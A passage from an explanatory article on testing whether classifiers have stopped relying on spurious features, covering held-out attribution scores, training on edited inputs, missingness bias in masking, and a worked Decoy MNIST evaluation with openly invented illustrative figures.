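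Independence between the methods is important for the converse inference, from a lower held-out score to lower reliance on the feature. If the held-out method's zero follows mathematically from the guided method's zero, as with gradient times input, it adds no evidence. Using more methods does not fully solve this problem. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) found in *You Shouldn't Trust Me* that a feature's apparent importance could fall under six attribution methods while the model's outputs could still vary with it.

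Held-out attribution scores can therefore stay high after a model stops relying on a feature, or fall while the model still relies on that feature. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about the model's outputs.

### Training on edited inputs

Heo and colleagues edit the irrelevant region during training as well as testing. They argue that gradient penalties alone work only if the function is smooth. In their Gaussian process model, a length scale $\theta$ sets the smoothness. The function's values at two points that differ by $d$ in one feature have correlation $\exp(-d^2/2\theta^2)$. At $d = 1$, this is 0.61 for $\theta = 1$ and 0.98 for $\theta = 5$. In such a model, the decoy could have its own long length scale, but smoothing a neural network also affects its response to the genuine features.

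Training on edits has a different guarantee. If $\delta$ is a change to the decoy $x_2$, then

$$|f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2)| \le 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}.$$

Here $\alpha/\beta$ is the average of $1/\theta^2$, $f_{\max}$ is the largest value of the function, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance in $x_2$ from any input to the nearest training point. $C$ is the largest distance in $x_2$ from any input to one where training has made the loss small, so it measures the gaps in training. If $C$ is small, the output can't move far, even when the function is not very smooth.

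Heo and colleagues compared seven corrective methods on four datasets. One method penalizes input gradients, and another penalizes contextual decomposition scores. Three others train on changes to the masked region. The first of these adds random noise, the second searches for the most harmful change, and the third uses interval bounds, which give a guaranteed range for the output over all changes up to a given size. The last two methods combine the gradient penalty with either the search or the interval bounds.

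Each digit image has a decoy beside the digit, as large as the digit itself. The leaf images have agar in the background, which the test replaces with a constant colour. The skin images are photographs of lesions, some with coloured patches. For these three datasets, the table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as the hardest digit or harmless lesions without a patch. The fourth dataset contains everyday photographs from six ImageNet classes. Its sensitivity score compares accuracy when noise is added to irrelevant regions with accuracy when noise is added to relevant ones, and the best score is 100.

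| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 96.4 | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 88.3 | 52.5 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | – | – |
| Search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 93.8 | 58.7 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | – | – |
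| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 94.6 | 65.0 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | – | – |

One of the two combinations did best on every dataset, except in plain accuracy on ImageNet. On the digits, the combinations had roughly double the worst-group accuracy of their component methods. The ImageNet results also fit the argument about smoothing. The gradient penalty alone lowered accuracy by 8 points, and noise in the irrelevant regions still lowered it by another 6. With the search added, the noise lowered accuracy by less than 1 point.

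These are favourable conditions because, for the digits, Heo and colleagues tuned each method on images in which the decoy no longer matched the label. A penalty on integrated gradients gave an average accuracy of 26.7% on the digits, compared with 72.5% for the gradient penalty.

Painting over the coloured patches beside harmless lesions with an average colour, an edit missing from Rieger and colleagues' study, reduced accuracy on these skin images. It fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with the search, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with interval bounds. Both networks evidently still used the patches, even though they had been trained on edits of them.

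The figures also help separate the effect of the patch from that of other differences between the lesions. On harmless lesions that never had a patch, the two networks scored 65.4% and 68.4%. For the first network, removing the patch eliminated the whole advantage. For the second, more than 13 points of the advantage remained, perhaps because lesions with patches are easier to recognise, as Heo and colleagues suspect. But accuracy after the edit varied by about 17 points across only three runs, so this split between the patch and other differences is very rough.

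### What edits can miss

An edit has to replace the feature with something, and no replacement is neutral. In Decoy MNIST, painting the square black to remove it would make it nearly match the decoy for a 9, and any uniform grey resembles the shade for some digit.

The replacement can also change which network looks better. Heo and colleagues tested the leaf networks with noise in the background as well as a constant colour. With mild noise, worst-group accuracy was nearly the same for the gradient penalty (66.1%) and the penalty combined with the search (67.2%). With the strongest noise, it was 34.8% for the penalty alone and 50.8% for the combination.

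Unnatural replacements can change a prediction regardless of what they cover. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 soon changed its predictions even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first, and it drifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble the pattern of black squares. Held-out methods that remove features have the same weakness. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different replacement colours, the top features for the ResNet agreed across colours little more than randomly chosen features would. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, avoided most of the problem because the researchers could drop patches from its input instead of blacking them out. Training the ResNet on images with half the patches blacked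 out also helped.

The same bias affects medical images. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), a vision transformer correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan but classified the scan as "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Sridhar and colleagues propose a linear correction of the model's output scores, fitted so that predictions on masked images match those on the intact images. This improved LIME and SHAP explanations, but it could undermine a test of reliance, because when hiding a decoy rightly changes a prediction, the correction is fitted to reverse that change.

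Another option is to replace regions with realistic content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills in regions with generated content and discards results that lead to unrelated classes. But even a realistic edit can reveal too much. Dembinsky and colleagues noticed that cutting a garment out of a picture leaves a garment-shaped hole, so they covered the garment with a circle when training the network to be uncertain without it.

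Editing one feature at a time does not reveal a model's dependence on features that matter only jointly, as in the saturation function. Other features matter to the output without predicting the label. Suppose $x_1$ is the true signal plus noise, $x_2$ is the noise alone, and the model computes $x_1 - x_2$. Editing $x_2$ changes the output, so the model relies on it, but only to remove the noise from $x_1$. Clark and colleagues call such features suppressors and warn that forcing a model to ignore them could lower its accuracy. A counterfactual test correctly measures the model's reliance on $x_2$ but doesn't show whether that reliance is harmful.

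Real counter-examples can test a classifier without artificial inputs. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for training texts that contain a suspicious cue but have a different label from the one the cue suggests. If the classifier predicts the suggested label much more often on these texts than on texts without the cue, it probably relies on the cue. UNMASK uses this test as a screen before creating edited texts. The screen can't detect a cue that always matches the label, because there are no counter-examples, and it may miss a cue that works only in combination with another. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) instead builds new test sets that follow the same rule as the training images. For example, it slices a piece out of each triangle to see whether a network trained to judge the triangles' orientation still applies the rule.

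### A worked evaluation

Decoy MNIST is a convenient case for combining these kinds of evidence. Suppose the guided method is the input gradient, penalised inside the grey square. The evaluation needs four groups of networks, with ten random seeds in each:

- networks trained on the decoy images without a penalty;
- networks trained with the penalty on the square;
- networks trained with the same penalty on random patches of the same size, as a control like the random highlights in visual question answering;
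- reference networks trained without a penalty on images whose squares have random shades.

The two held-out methods should work differently from each other, as LIME and contextual decomposition do. LIME should fill each hidden square with a randomly chosen shade. As in the work of Adebayo and colleagues, the attributions should come from images that contain the decoy, for the class that the decoy indicates.

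The counterfactual test repaints each square in the shade paired with another digit and measures how often the prediction switches to that digit. The shade and the pen strokes are each familiar to the network, and only their combination is new. A second round uses faded digits, in case the square matters only when the digit is hard to read. The penalty weight has to be chosen without looking at any of these results.

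Raw scores are hard to compare across methods, so it helps to calculate how much of the original excess over the reference remains:

$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{penalised}} - m_{\text{reference}}}{m_{\text{unpenalised}} - m_{\text{reference}}}$$

A value of 1 means no change, and 0 means the penalised networks match the reference. The figures in the table are invented to show the calculation.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty on square | Penalty on random patches | Reference | $\rho$, square | $\rho$, random |
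| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradient in the square (guided) | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.67 |
| LIME score of the square | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Contextual decomposition score of the square | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Predictions that follow the new shade (%) | 45 | 4 | 41 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.91 |

LIME's score of 0.22 is close to the 0.20 of the reference networks, for which the square was not useful. Without that comparison, 0.22 would look like substantial leftover reliance, because it is almost half the original score. The negative value for the guided method means the penalty pushed the gradient below the level of the reference networks. That extra reduction is specific to the explanation, although most of the change is real. The random patches had little effect, so the position of the mask mattered.

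The remaining 3-point gap in the last row may come from variation between seeds. If the percentage varies between networks with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between the means of two groups of ten has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the gap could easily be chance. With three networks per group, the standard error would be about 3.3 points. Testing more images would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from differences between networks.

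The table covers cases where the guided score has fallen, and compares the other measures with their values in the unpenalised networks. Other results would need a different interpretation.

| | Predictions follow the new shade less | Predictions follow the new shade as before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Held-out scores fall** | Reliance has fallen | The explanations have changed under several methods, but reliance has not |
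| **Held-out scores stay put** | Reliance has fallen, and the held-out methods do not show it | The change is specific to the guided method |

In the top left cell, if the random patches work as well as the mask, the effect probably came from the penalty restraining the network in general rather than from the mask, as seems to have happened with contextual decomposition penalties that used misplaced masks. Accuracy needs checking too, because a network that gives every image the same answer will also ignore the shade.

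The original argument goes wrong in the bottom left cell because it would lead a reader to infer unchanged reliance from the unchanged scores. The reference networks' scores usually show why. If they are as high as the penalised networks' scores, the held-out method highlights the square whether or not a network uses it. This may have happened with training on corrected examples, where accuracy was high but the LIME score stayed well above zero. If the reference networks score clearly lower, the swaps may be missing a dependence that appears only with faded digits.

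In the top right cell, the swap results should count for more than the attribution maps, however many attribution methods agree, because the network's answers still change with the shade and both the old and the new shade appeared in training. An investigator who had only the held-out scores would wrongly approve this network.

The original argument reaches the right conclusion only in the bottom right cell, but the swaps establish that conclusion. The held-out scores also show that these methods can still warn a user about the square. Heo and colleagues' leaf networks with the contextual decomposition penalty come close to this cell. SmoothGrad, which was held out, still highlighted mainly the agar, and worst-group accuracy with the agar replaced was 54.2%, compared with 54.8% without a penalty. Heo and colleagues do not report the guided scores, so the penalty may have changed nothing.
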